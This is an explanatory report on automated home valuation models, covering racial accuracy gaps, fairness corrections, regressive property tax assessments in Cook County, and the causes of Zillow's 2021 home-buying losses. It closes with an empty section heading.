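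The 5.7 points are much less than the 30.6-point raw gap between redlined majority-Black neighborhoods and majority-White ones, but the raw gap also reflects price and other differences. The 5.7 points do not mean that the AVM used the old maps. If redlined areas contain more homes in unusual condition and the "other factors" do not fully capture this, c will include its effect. The first-stage results are far larger than the 23% price gap that Brookings first estimated nationally for a half-Black neighborhood. The two comparisons are not identical, but this suggests that the controls missed some differences between homes.

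Inman's *Veros says its AVM isn't tripped up by historical redlining boundaries* (2023) describes a redlining test that Veros ran on its own AVM in Los Angeles. Veros economists Reena Agrawal and Eric Fox chose four places where a hazardous zone borders one with a better grade, and looked at single-family homes within two or three blocks of the boundary. After they controlled for physical attributes such as floor area and lot size, the AVM gave comparable estimates on both sides.

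This is compatible with the Atlanta result because Agrawal and Fox compared the estimates with each other, whereas Neal and colleagues compared them with sale prices. If buyers pay less on one side of a boundary for otherwise similar homes, equal estimates will be wrong on at least one side. Homes close to a boundary may also differ from those deep inside a redlined area. Agrawal and Fox did find that quality and condition vary more in the redlined areas, which would tend to increase the errors of a model without condition data.

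### The Veros study in Chicago

Agrawal and Fox's 2022 study is the most detailed public test by an AVM vendor. Bozorgi (2023), who runs the vendor, Veros, submitted the study to federal regulators on the company's behalf in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models 2023*. It covers 50 Chicago ZIP codes, including 15 that are majority-Black, 18 that are majority-White and seven that are majority-Hispanic. For each home sold in December 2021, Agrawal and Fox used the last estimate that Veros's model, VeroVALUE, produced before the sale. They then calculated each ZIP code's median percentage error and the shares of homes that the model undervalued or overvalued by at least 15%.

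The median error ranged from 1.71% to 3.96%. Agrawal and Fox controlled for the age of the housing, the number of rooms, the vacancy rate and the share of homes sold, and found no statistically significant relation between racial makeup and the median error. Only the share of homes sold was significant at the 5% level, with smaller errors where a larger share had sold.

Agrawal and Fox conclude that the model is no less accurate in minority communities. Their regression supports only the narrower claim that race adds little to predicting the model's error once the other factors are known. If the model is less accurate in Black neighborhoods because fewer homes sell there, residents still get worse estimates, but controlling for sales removes that gap from the result. The test was also too small to rule out a modest gap. The published coefficient and p-value imply a margin of error of roughly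 half a percentage point either way for the difference between an all-Black and an all-White ZIP code, and the typical median error was only 2.4%.

The results for large errors are less reassuring. Undervaluations of 15% or more had no significant relation to the Black share of residents, but large overvaluations were more common where that share was higher. They made up 5.7% of sales in a ZIP code with no Black residents and 7.1% in one that was half Black, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Extending the same line gives about 8.5% for an all-Black ZIP code, about 50% higher than the rate in one with no Black residents.

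Agrawal and Fox reported this pattern but considered it small. They looked for two forms of bias, undervaluation in minority areas and overvaluation in White areas, so they did not treat more overvaluation in Black areas as bias. A second vendor, HouseCanary, described a similar pattern as an advantage, saying that its estimates became more favorable to homeowners as the minority share of a neighborhood rose, according to National Mortgage Professional's *HouseCanary* (2021).

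A high estimate can help an owner who wants to borrow, and human appraisals in Black neighborhoods are more often too low. Brown and Engler consider overvaluation usually the less harmful error for individuals, but they note that it can lead an owner to take on more debt than a sale would repay. This risk matters most for home equity loans and credit lines, where lenders often rely on an AVM without ordering an appraisal.

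### Do the results conflict?

| | Urban Institute | Veros |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Atlanta and Memphis, plus Washington in 2020 | Chicago |
| Comparison | Majority-Black and majority-White neighborhoods | ZIP codes with different racial shares |
| Main measure | Percentage error | Median percentage error, and share of errors of 15% or more |
| Main controls | Property differences, neighborhood conditions and turnover; condition in 2022 | Age, rooms, vacancy and share of homes sold |
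| Result | Larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighborhoods | No link to median error, but more large overvaluations as the Black share rises |
| Interest | Research organization that recommends housing policy | Sells the AVM it tested |

The Atlanta redlining analysis found an error of 12.5% even in majority-White neighborhoods, more than three times the median error in Veros's worst ZIP code. Several features of the Chicago test could explain the difference. A median largely ignores the extreme errors that drive up an average. VeroVALUE also combines several smaller models, and when their estimates differ widely, it gives either no value or one with a low confidence score. Leaving out homes that are hard to value makes a model look more accurate, and if those homes are concentrated in Black neighborhoods, it also makes the model's errors look more equal between Black and White neighborhoods.

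The timing of the estimates may also have helped. VeroVALUE uses data from multiple listing services (the databases where agents advertise homes), and Veros refreshes its data daily. An estimate made just before a sale could therefore draw on the asking price, which is often close to the final price. When Veros announced a 2025 paper on AVM testing, it said that some current testing practices have built-in biases that can skew the results.

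AVMs also differ in which homes they value well. Kennedy (2021), in *FHFA Request for Information on Appraisal-related Policies, Practices, and Processes*, gives an example from AVMetrics, the independent testing company he founded. In one of its studies, the best model produced 129,000 valuations with very low confidence. The second-best model valued about 38,000 of the same homes with high confidence, and those values were quite accurate. Good models overall can also do poorly at particular price levels, including low-priced entry-level homes. So the models the Urban Institute examined could have a racial gap in percentage error that VeroVALUE does not have.

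Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from differences in models and measures. One real disagreement remains. The Urban Institute found that race still predicted percentage error after controlling for turnover, while Veros found no such effect on its median error. Testing several AVMs on the same homes would show whether the models or the methods explain the difference.

In AVMetrics' quarterly blind tests, vendors receive lists of between 750,000 and 1.2 million recently sold properties without the sale prices and return their estimates within 48 hours. But in its 2023 comments to federal regulators, AVMetrics called testing for fair lending bias "very new and undeveloped everywhere". In November 2022, Veros announced that it had extended its own study to Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia and had again found no racial bias.

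### Can a fairness correction help without reducing accuracy?

Developers can also change a model to make its predictions depend less on race. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, tried this with 232,057 houses in San Antonio, Texas. They built six models to predict each home's yearly percentage change in value from its physical features and neighborhood data such as unemployment and the share of renters. The models did not use race as an input.

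The researchers measured fairness by testing whether predictions differed between groups of neighborhoods ("independence") and whether they differed between groups among homes with the same actual outcome ("separation"). In most comparisons, the actual changes in value had little relation to race or ethnicity, but the predictions were often more strongly related. When the researchers compared majority non-Hispanic White tracts with all others, the actual changes scored 0.03 on one measure of independence, where zero means no relation. The predictions of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.40, and those of the best model scored 0.07.

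Almajed and colleagues then tested two corrections. The first transforms the input data before training to remove straight-line correlations with race or ethnicity, and it brought no clear improvement overall. The second adds a fairness constraint to the training, so that the model balances accuracy against differences between groups. It improved the median independence score by about 23% and the median separation score by about 6%, while average prediction error barely changed.

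The models behind these medians differed widely. In the same comparison of tracts, the constraint cut the score of XGBoost, another program that combines decision trees, from 0.28 to 0.10, but raised the score of TabNet, a neural network, from 0.20 to 0.49. A developer would have to test the correction on each model before relying on it.

The study also does not show whether a correction would equalize errors. A model that forecast 5% growth for every home would satisfy independence, but its errors could be much larger in one neighborhood than in another. Only 5,893 of the houses were in majority-Black tracts. The "actual" values were the local appraisal district's estimates for tax purposes, so a model could match them closely and still reproduce the district's errors.

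Evidence from property taxation also suggests that models can be made fairer without becoming less accurate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) found no general tradeoff between fairness and accuracy when comparing its models with a simple linear model and with existing tax assessments. It notes that tradeoffs may be more common with other baselines. Better data can improve both fairness and accuracy if the original model ignored useful information, but a model that already uses all the available data has less room for such gains.

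### Why would percentage errors be larger?

Lower prices explain part of the gap because the same dollar error, such as one caused by an unrecorded defect, is a larger percentage of a lower price. If a house needs a new $20,000 roof and the AVM's data don't show it, the estimate may be about 25% too high for a home that would otherwise sell for $100,000 (a $100,000 estimate against an $80,000 price), but only about 5% too high for one that would otherwise sell for $400,000. The percentage errors would differ even if bad roofs were equally common in both neighborhoods.

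Missing condition data is therefore a plausible cause, but it is a data limit, as in Cook County, rather than a specification failure. A gap of up to 5 points remained after the Urban Institute controlled for condition, though condition data can miss problems inside a home, such as old wiring.

A shortage of comparable sales is also a data limit that could explain larger errors. Veros found smaller errors where more homes had sold, which supports this explanation, but the Urban Institute still found a gap after controlling for turnover. Turnover is an imperfect measure of how much a model can learn from nearby sales. A model may estimate a townhouse's value more accurately from twenty sales of nearly identical townhouses than from fifty sales of houses that differ in age, size and condition.

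Prices can also vary more among homes that look alike in the records. Some of this variation comes from differences in condition, which better data could capture. The rest may come from bargaining or from owners who have to sell quickly, and no model can predict all of it. In that case, part of the measured error comes from the benchmark, because the price from one hurried sale is a poor guide to what a home would normally sell for.

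A loss function based on squared error in dollars can cause a specification failure, because it does little to limit percentage errors on cheap homes. Fitting the model to the logarithm of the price instead makes equal percentage errors count about equally. A developer could check for this failure by fitting the same model to the same sales both ways. Any part of the racial gap that disappeared under the second method would have come from the loss function, and more data would not have been the right remedy. Outsiders can rarely run this check, because valuation model vendors reveal little about their algorithms.

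A buyer of AVMs can make a similar mistake when scoring them. Brown and Engler cite a test by Fitch Ratings in which seven AVM providers came within 10% of the sale price for at least 95% of properties. A model could score 95% overall while scoring 97% in the neighborhoods with nine-tenths of the homes and only 77% in the rest. If a lender wants reliable values everywhere, the overall score is the wrong test. It also gives the developer the wrong incentive, because a one-point improvement in the larger group raises the score nine times as much as one in the smaller group.

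## How can an accurate tax assessment model still overtax cheaper homes?

An assessment model can predict sale prices well on average and still overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. When its data omit some of what determines a price, the predictions with the smallest average error lie closer to the middle than the actual prices do. Two papers from 2026 test remedies. One finds that adding data usually makes assessments both more accurate and fairer. The other changes the loss function of a Cook County model, which makes the predictions fairer but slightly increases their proportional error.

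### Why assessors value every home

A property tax divides the cost of schools, roads and other services among owners in proportion to what their properties are worth. Only some homes sell in any year, so the assessor has to estimate the value of the rest. An owner's share of the tax depends mainly on how their property's estimate compares with the others. If the assessor valued every property 10% too high and the government needed the same total revenue, the tax rate would fall and nobody's bill would change. If the assessor valued only the cheap homes 10% too high, their owners would pay part of everyone else's share.

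Equal treatment across price levels is therefore part of the assessor's stated goal. Assessors check it with the assessment ratio, which is a home's assessed value divided by its sale price. The ratio should be about the same for cheap and expensive homes. Suppose three homes share a tax bill of $13,200:

| Sale price | Assessed value | Assessment ratio | Tax | Tax if all ratios were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
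| $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.20 | $2,400 | $1,886 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 1.00 | $4,000 | $3,771 |
| $400,000 | $340,000 | 0.85 | $6,800 | $7,543 |

The owner of the cheapest home pays 2.4% of its price in tax, and the owner of the most expensive home pays 1.7%. This assessment is regressive, and it costs the owner of the cheapest home $514.

### Why predictions move toward the middle

Buyers tour a home before they make an offer, but assessors usually know only what they can see from outside or find in records. Suppose two houses look identical in the assessor's data. One has a new kitchen and sells for $250,000, while the other is run-down and sells for $150,000. The model has to give both the same value, and the value with the smallest squared error is $200,000. The cheaper house is then assessed at 1.33 times its sale price and the more expensive one at 0.80 times.

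The same thing happens across a whole county. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, a paper by researchers at MIT and the Cook County Assessor's Office, show that even the best possible squared-error model has this pattern if its features do not explain all the variation in prices. For a model fitted to the logarithm of price, the size of the effect follows from the same argument:

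slope of log(assessment ratio) against log(sale price) = −(share of the variation in log price that the features leave unexplained)

If the features explain 85% of the variation, the slope is −0.15, and a home that sells for twice as much as another has a ratio about 10% lower on average. Fitting the logarithm stops dollar errors on expensive homes from dominating the loss, but it does not remove this effect.

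A model that predicted every price perfectly would give every home a ratio of 1, so the missing features are a limitation of the data. The objective is misspecified when an office judges its model by average error alone, because the office's stated goal depends on how the errors are distributed between cheap and expensive homes.

### Three statistics for checking assessments

The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) recommends several statistics for ratio studies, of which three are the most common.

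The coefficient of dispersion (COD) measures how widely the ratios vary:

COD = 100 × average distance of the ratios from the median ratio ÷ median ratio

In the example, the median is 1.00 and the distances are 0.20, 0 and 0.15. Their average is about 0.117, so the COD is 11.7.

The price-related differential (PRD) compares two averages:

PRD = mean ratio ÷ (total assessed value ÷ total sale price)

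The mean ratio of assessed value to price is 1.017. Dividing the total assessed value of $660,000 by the total price of $700,000 gives 0.943. The price-related differential (PRD) is the first figure divided by the second, which is 1.08. Expensive homes count for more in the second figure, so a PRD above 1 suggests that their ratios are lower than those of cheaper homes.

The price-related bias (PRB) is a regression slope that estimates how much the ratio changes, as a fraction of the median ratio, each time a home's value doubles. Value here is the average of the home's sale price and its assessed value, with the assessed value first divided by the median ratio. The example's PRB is about −0.20, so the ratio falls by about 20% of the median ratio with each doubling.

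| Statistic | Acceptable range | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COD | 5 to 15 in older or more varied areas, 5 to 10 in newer or more uniform ones | 11.7 | Passes the limit of 15 |
| PRD | 0.98 to 1.03 | 1.08 | Fails |
| PRB | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.20 | Fails |

An office that checked only the COD would approve assessments that fail the other two tests, because the COD does not depend on which homes have the high ratios. If the $100,000 home had a ratio of 0.85 and the $400,000 home had a ratio of 1.20, the COD would still be 11.7, but the PRD would be 0.93 and the owner of the most expensive home would pay too much.

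The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy cautions in *Equity in Property Tax Assessments* (2024) that a few high-priced properties can make the PRD falsely indicate regressivity. For instance, if ten $200,000 homes all have a ratio of 1.00 and one $5 million mansion has a ratio of 0.80, the PRD is 1.15, even though the assessor treated the ten ordinary homes identically.

IAAO's 2013 *Standard on Ratio Studies* treats a very good score, a COD below 5, as possible evidence of "sales chasing", in which an office revalues recently sold homes to match their sale prices. Ratio studies use only sold homes, so sales chasing improves every statistic while unsold homes keep their old errors.

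These ranges may change. IAAO's *New draft Ratio Studies standard exposed* (2026) says the 2013 standard remains the recommended guidance until the board approves a new one. The May 2026 draft of the *Standard on Ratio Studies* proposes a new main test of fairness across price levels, the Vertical Equity Indicator. It is the median ratio of the most expensive group of homes minus that of the cheapest group, divided by the overall median, and the acceptable range is −10% to 10%. With each home as its own group, the example scores −35%. Some members objected to relying on the new indicator. IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in July 2026 the board agreed it was the preferred measure but that assessors could use others, and that a third draft was still to come.

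### Can fair assessments look regressive?

All these statistics treat the sale price as evidence of market value, but sale prices contain errors too. Suppose two homes are each worth $200,000 and the assessor values both at that amount. One owner has to move quickly and accepts $180,000, while the other finds an eager buyer who pays $220,000. The ratios of assessment to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91. The home with the lower price has the higher ratio, so the assessments look regressive even though both are correct.

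Sorting homes by assessed value creates the opposite bias, because a home that the assessor overvalues has a high ratio and also moves into a more expensive group. The PRB uses the average of the two values to reduce both biases. The biases cancel out only if sale prices and assessments are about equally far from the true values.

This objection is hard to settle because an unusually low price affects the statistics the same way whether it comes from a hurried sale or a ruined kitchen. Only the ruined kitchen means that the owner is paying too much tax. An auditor who has only prices and assessments cannot tell which one caused the low price.

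Still, the errors in sale prices would have to be large to explain strong regressivity. Suppose sale prices typically differ from market value by 10%, and the standard deviation of log prices is 0.6, so that a home one standard deviation above the middle sells for 1.8 times as much. The errors alone would then lower the ratio of assessed value to sale price by about 2% for each doubling of price. Acevedo Villena and colleagues measured a PRB of about −0.09 for the unmodified Cook County model, a drop of about 9% per doubling. Errors could explain more of that drop if the prices of cheap homes are especially erratic, and the ratios in the study's data did vary more among the cheapest sales.

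### Cook County before and after its reforms

Cook County's assessments were once a prominent example of regressivity. Christopher Berry, a public policy professor at the University of Chicago, used homes that sold between 2011 and 2015 to estimate the value of every home in the county, then compared ten price groups. The assessor's office had said publicly that its new model was better than the old one by every measure. University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment* describes how the reporter Jason Grotto used a public records request to get the code the office was using. Berry found that it was the old model.

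Civic Consulting Alliance's *Residential Property Assessment in Cook County* (2018), a review requested by the county board's president and the assessor, confirmed that assessments were more variable and more regressive than industry standards allow. Berry later estimated that these assessments had shifted $1.9 billion in taxes from the owners of the most valuable 30% of properties to everyone else between 2010 and 2018, according to The Real Deal's *Chicago tax assessor credited with some fixes to unfair system* (2025).

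The problem extended beyond Chicago and had a racial dimension. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard estimated that Black residents pay 10% more in property tax, and Hispanic residents 13% more, for the same public services, after controlling for the taxing jurisdiction, income and property characteristics. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* cites these figures and calls the result a double penalty, because homes in majority-Black neighborhoods sell for less and their owners pay tax at a higher rate. Even if discrimination has lowered those prices, bringing assessments closer to them would reduce the owners' tax bills.

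Fritz Kaegi became Cook County assessor in 2019 and oversaw the move from linear regression to LightGBM. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *New Study Shows 2019 Cook County Property Tax Assessments Met Standards* (2021) reports that an IAAO study found the initial 2019 assessments in the northern suburbs met the standards for accuracy, uniformity and equity. In September 2025, Berry published an evaluation covering 2019 to 2024, which found that the office had "dramatically reduced" the earlier regressivity and that assessments met industry standards for fairness.

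Sources differ on how much money was involved. The assessor's office says in *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025) that middle- and lower-income homeowners saved $1.9 billion. The Real Deal gives the same figure for the shift before the reforms. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, which Berry coauthored, reports a reduction of more than $1 billion for the owners of the cheapest 70% of homes.

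Fairness improved more clearly than accuracy. The Chicago Tribune's *Study finds Kaegi has improved fairness in Cook County property assessments* reports that Berry found the office increasingly undervalued homes on average and that its assessments had not necessarily become more accurate. Undervaluing all homes by the same percentage does not change how homeowners split the tax among themselves, but it shifts some of the tax to businesses if the office values business property in full.

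Appeals have shifted taxes from businesses to homeowners. A separate agency, the Board of Review, has the final say on assessments that owners appeal. After the 2024 reassessment of Chicago, it cut commercial values by 17%, according to the assessor's *Chicago Homeowners See Tax Burden Increase After Appeals Conclude*. The Cook County Treasurer's Office examined more than 2 million appeals from 2021 to 2023 and found that businesses received nearly 90% of the reductions in assessed value. This lowered their taxes by more than $3 billion, most of which fell on residential property. A ratio study of homes alone would not detect this shift. In the northern suburbs, the board cut commercial values by 14% in 2025, down from 20% in 2022, but homes still made up their largest share of the tax base since at least 2019, according to the assessor's *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift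 in 2025 Reassessment*.

Appeals can also make home assessments more regressive while making them more accurate. Between 2021 and 2023, Cook County owners of homes in the top fifth by sale price appealed four times as often as owners of homes in the bottom fifth. When the owner of an expensive home wins a justified reduction, average error falls, but overvalued cheap homes whose owners did not appeal stay overvalued.

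### Adding data

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* found that accuracy and fairness rarely conflict, based on 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. It measured accuracy by average percentage error, and fairness by the PRD and two other measures of regressivity. Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones. By one measure, the slope of the log ratio against the log sale price, 98% of counties had regressive assessments. Errors in sale prices push that slope below zero, so 98% is probably an overestimate.

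A more accurate model does not have to be fairer. For two models with the same average prediction, the paper's result, with everything in logarithms, reduces to:

change in fairness ∝ change in the variance of predictions − change in mean squared error

A new model with smaller errors is fairer than the old one if its predictions are spread at least as widely, but less fair if that spread shrinks by more than the errors do.

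The researchers ran two experiments to find out which happens in practice. In the first, they built two simple linear models for each of 2,059 counties. One used the timing of the sale and three property characteristics, such as floor area and year built. The other added between one and twelve more characteristics. They trained the models on earlier sales and tested them on the latest year. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

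The formula for the slope suggests why the result is so one-sided. In a model that minimizes squared error, the regressive slope comes from the variation that the features leave unexplained. A useful new feature reduces that variation, so the predictions become both more accurate and less regressive.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a random forest to predict sale prices from counties' existing assessments and the sale date, then added census data on the surrounding few blocks, such as income, education and unemployment, but not race. They excluded 17 states that cap annual increases in assessed value, because a cap can keep assessments away from market value no matter how good the model is. The census data made a significant difference in 238 of the 1,619 counties in the remaining states. Accuracy and fairness both improved in 229 of these counties, and in the other nine,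 one improved and the other worsened. On average, assessments fell in areas where more than about 30% of residents were Black and rose elsewhere.

Adding census data is a cheap way for some counties to improve their assessments, but most counties saw no significant change. Many offices could also improve their valuation methods. In a 2019 IAAO survey, only 16% of offices used automated valuation models, and the others relied on methods such as valuation tables and comparable sales chosen by hand. Cook County already uses census data in its model, so it has to find other ways to improve.

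### Changing the loss function

Acevedo Villena and colleagues kept Cook County's data and type of model and changed only what the model minimizes. They used 95 features and 382,897 sales from 2016 to 2024. Like the assessor's office, they held back the most recent 10% of sales for a first test. They then refitted the models on the full set and tested them again on 26,641 sales from 2025. They excluded condominiums because the county values them with a separate model.

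The starting point was a LightGBM model that minimizes squared error in log price. It was more accurate than a linear regression on the same sales but also more regressive. It mainly overvalued the cheapest tenth of homes. Their median ratio was 1.15 in the first test, while the medians of the other nine groups were between 0.91 and 0.96. If tax bills were based on these predictions, owners of the cheapest homes would pay a rate at least a fifth higher than other owners.

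The researchers tried two new loss functions. The "Direct" method adds a penalty for any overall trend in the errors:

loss = average squared log error + (ρ ÷ 2) × (covariance of log errors with log prices)²

The covariance is negative when the model overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones, and squaring it penalizes a trend in either direction. The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

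The "Surrogate" method gives each sale a weight in the squared error instead:

weight = 1 + ρ × (log price − average log price)²

With ρ = 1, a home at the center of the price distribution has a weight of 1, and one that sells for a fifth of that price has a weight of about 3.6. Errors on very cheap and very expensive homes therefore add more to the training loss than equal errors on mid-priced homes. Neither method needs the price of an unsold home, because the penalty applies only during training.

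The results for the 38,290 sales in the first test were:

| Model | Average error | COD | PRD | PRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $90,092 | 24.7 | 1.042 | −0.016 |
| LightGBM without a penalty | $75,976 | 21.6 | 1.069 | −0.088 |
| Direct, ρ ≈ 2.2 | $74,008 | 21.6 | 1.051 | −0.062 |
| Surrogate, ρ ≈ 0.95 | $75,468 | 21.4 | 1.049 | −0.045 |
| Surrogate, ρ ≈ 10 | $78,110 | 22.2 | 1.024 | 0.013 |

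The milder Surrogate setting cut the size of the PRB by 49%, which brought it within the acceptable range. On the 2025 sales, it cut the size by 39%, from −0.103 to −0.062, but −0.062 is still outside the range. None of the models met the COD limit of 15.

These figures do not necessarily conflict with Berry's finding that the county's assessments meet fairness standards. Berry evaluated the values the county issued, while Acevedo Villena and colleagues tested the raw predictions of a research version of the model, without the later adjustments and review by staff.

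The fairer models had slightly lower average dollar error, but part of that gain came from a change in the overall level of predictions, which had been somewhat low in the original model. Log error, which is close to percentage error when errors are small, rose by 3.1% in the first test and 1.7% in 2025 for the milder Surrogate model. Some increase is expected because the original model already minimizes log error on its training data. The increase is small for small corrections, but it grows faster than the correction does. In a simplified linear version of the problem, doubling a small correction roughly quadruples the added squared error.

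A much simpler fix worked nearly as well as the Direct method at moderate strength. Moving each of the original model's log predictions 2.7% further from the average, without retraining, brought the PRB to −0.066 and the average error to $74,151. Moving them 16% further from the average instead, enough to remove the overall trend in earlier validation data, raised the average error to $87,182.

Strong corrections can also create new unfairness that doesn't show up in the summary statistics. At high settings, the Surrogate method substantially undervalued some lower- and middle-priced homes while still overvaluing the very cheapest. These errors partly offset each other in the PRB, so the PRB could be close to zero even when owners at different price levels paid different rates. Acevedo Villena and colleagues therefore also plotted the median ratio for each of 30 price groups.

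The tradeoff also appeared outside Chicago. In eight other counties, both methods reduced the PRB on 2025 sales, by a median of 62% for Direct and 64% for Surrogate. Log error rose in every county, usually by a small amount, but the increase reached 11.1% in one county with the Surrogate method.

The two 2026 papers are compatible because new data can reduce the total error, while a new loss function mostly redistributes the error that remains. The Cook County office has added the Direct penalty to its public code as an option but has not yet evaluated it in its own modeling process. The paper does not recommend a penalty strength.

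## Why did Zillow lose money when it bought homes using price forecasts?

The property website Zillow lost about $880 million in 2021 on Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes, repaired them and resold them. The company blamed its inability to forecast prices a few months ahead. Investors who sued it alleged that, to buy more homes, managers had raised offers above the prices its models and analysts had set. Economists who study such businesses point to adverse selection. Owners tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse offers that are too low, so a buyer can overpay even if its estimates are right on average. All three explanations could be true, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

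### From the Zestimate to an offer

Zillow is best known for the Zestimate, a free estimate of what a home is worth today, which covers more than 100 million US homes. In April 2018 the company also became an "iBuyer", or instant buyer, which uses an AVM to make quick cash offers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), summarized the process as the investors described it:

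1. An owner who liked the Zestimate asked Zillow for an offer.
2. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate.
3. Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.
4. Zillow made an offer. If the owner accepted, Zillow repaired the home and put it on the market.

In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, which cut out the pricing expert.

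The Zestimate estimated a home's current value, but Zillow's purchase forecast had to predict its price three to six months later. Suppose Zillow pays $400,000 for a home worth exactly that today and has costs of $24,000 after the seller's fee. If Zillow expects prices to rise 6% before the resale, it expects to break even. If they rise only 2%, the home sells for $408,000 and Zillow loses $16,000, even though the Zestimate was perfect.

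### The losses and the company's explanation

Zillow (2021) announced the closure of its home-buying business on November 2, 2021, along with its third-quarter results. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. The Real Deal (2022) reported an average loss of about $25,000 per home sold, before interest. That is about 6% of the average price of the homes Zillow sold in the fourth quarter.

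Chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". On the earnings call, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home, but it made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton thought the company could fix its forecasts in most markets. But he said the business had to become much larger to be consistently profitable, and at that size another bad forecast could endanger the whole company.

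The write-downs were also forecasts, since they depended on the prices Zillow expected to get for its unsold homes. In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the homes faster and on better terms than it had projected, so it had probably been too pessimistic when it closed the business.

According to chief financial officer Allen Parker, Zillow's forecasts lagged behind rapidly rising prices in early 2021, and managers decided to buy homes faster. Prices then kept rising, but much more slowly. A slowdown like this mainly hurts a buyer that has already paid for the growth it expected.

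### How a model with no average error can overpay

Suppose every home in a city is worth $300,000, and a company offers $330,000 half the time and $270,000 the other half, so its average error is zero. If owners know what their homes are worth and sell only for at least that much, they accept only the $330,000 offers, and the company overpays by 10% on every home it buys.

A buyer therefore needs to know the error on the homes whose owners accept, not the average error across all homes. The company could stop overpaying without perfect estimates. If it cut every offer by about 9%, the high offers would fall to $300,000, which is what the homes are worth. Its offers would then be about 9% too low on average, so they would do worse on a test of average error even though the company would no longer overpay.

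Zillow bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer. Owners know about problems the model doesn't, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbor, so the sellers who accepted were probably not a random sample, and Zillow risked overpaying them. Zhang, Lu and Gui note in *iBuyer vs Agent* that quick offers leave no time for a thorough inspection, so iBuyers rely partly on what sellers report about their homes.

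The most detailed evidence comes from *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020, revised 2022), a working paper on sales in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta between 2013 and 2018. Recorded features, location and date explained over 80% of the price variation in iBuyers' deals, compared with 68% in other sales. This suggests that other buyers and sellers used information the iBuyers' models lacked. The iBuyers avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price, and they earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did trade. Adverse selection could explain this pattern, but so could the ordinary difficulty of pricing unusual homes.

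iBuyers still made money in those years because many owners would take less in return for a quick sale. On average, they paid 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes, a discount of about $9,000. The discount gave them a cushion against overpaying.

In a fast market, that cushion shrinks. An owner who can sell through an agent within weeks has little reason to give up $9,000 for speed, so the owners who still accept are mostly those whose homes the iBuyer has overvalued. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a market in which homes typically sold in 30 days instead of about 90, the iBuyers' market share fell almost to zero, and about 80% of the homes their models rated as good were poor. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier.

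The simulation shows that Zillow was buying in conditions that favor adverse selection, but its data end in 2018, so they don't measure what happened to Zillow's purchases in 2021. Adverse selection can't be the whole explanation, because Zillow made an unusually large profit per home in the second quarter, when the market was already fast. Rapidly rising prices may have hidden the overpayment until price growth slowed.

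### Offers above the model's price

Zillow had set a target of buying 5,000 homes a month by 2024 and was behind its competitors. The investors alleged that it began "Project Ketchup" to catch up, after concluding that its models were underestimating price growth. They said managers in this program added "overlays" to the prices that the algorithm and pricing analysts produced. The 2022 ruling puts the average increase at 4% to 8% across all markets between about June and August 2021. A later ruling in the case, *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), mentions increases of up to 7%, after which purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow publicly attributed the growth in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand from sellers.

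These allegations are based partly on accounts from former employees, which Zillow tried to discredit. The judge had to assume the allegations were true when he let most of the case proceed in 2022. But they fit Parker's statement that managers chose to speed up buying when the forecasts were too low.

Overlays and adverse selection can reinforce each other. In this illustration, the errors in a company's offers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the home's value. The company normally aims to pay 4% less than a home is worth. Owners accept offers up to 8% below the home's value in an ordinary market, but only up to 1% below it in a fast one.

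| Situation | Owners who accept | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 79% | 2.2% below value |
| Fast market | 27% | 2.1% above value |
| Fast market, every offer raised by 5% of value | 66% | 3.8% above value |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows. The faster market alone turns a discount into an overpayment. The overlay then more than doubles the number of purchases, which the investors said also happened at Zillow. The average overpayment rises by less than five points, because the higher offers also attract owners whose homes the model had valued correctly. But the total overpayment more than quadruples, because the company buys so many more homes.

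Overlays alone probably don't explain Zillow's losses. If the homes it sold in the second quarter had cost 4% to 8% more, its 5.76% gain would have become anything from a 1.8% gain to a 2.2% loss, close to its target of staying within 2% of breaking even. Something else must have pushed the expected result down to a loss of 5% to 7%. Slower price growth, adverse selection and higher costs could all have done so.

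### Renovation delays

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The company said shortages of labor and materials had delayed renovations, and conceded that it had overestimated how quickly it could expand. Delays increase interest and upkeep costs and expose the owner to price changes for longer.

The investors blamed the delays partly on Zillow, alleging that it tried to recover some of what it had overpaid by ordering smaller renovations and paying contractors less, and that contractors then turned down work. If so, the labor shortage was partly a result of rapid growth rather than a separate cause. The delays were probably a secondary cause, since Zillow attributed the $304 million write-down to what it had paid for the homes.

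### What the public record can settle

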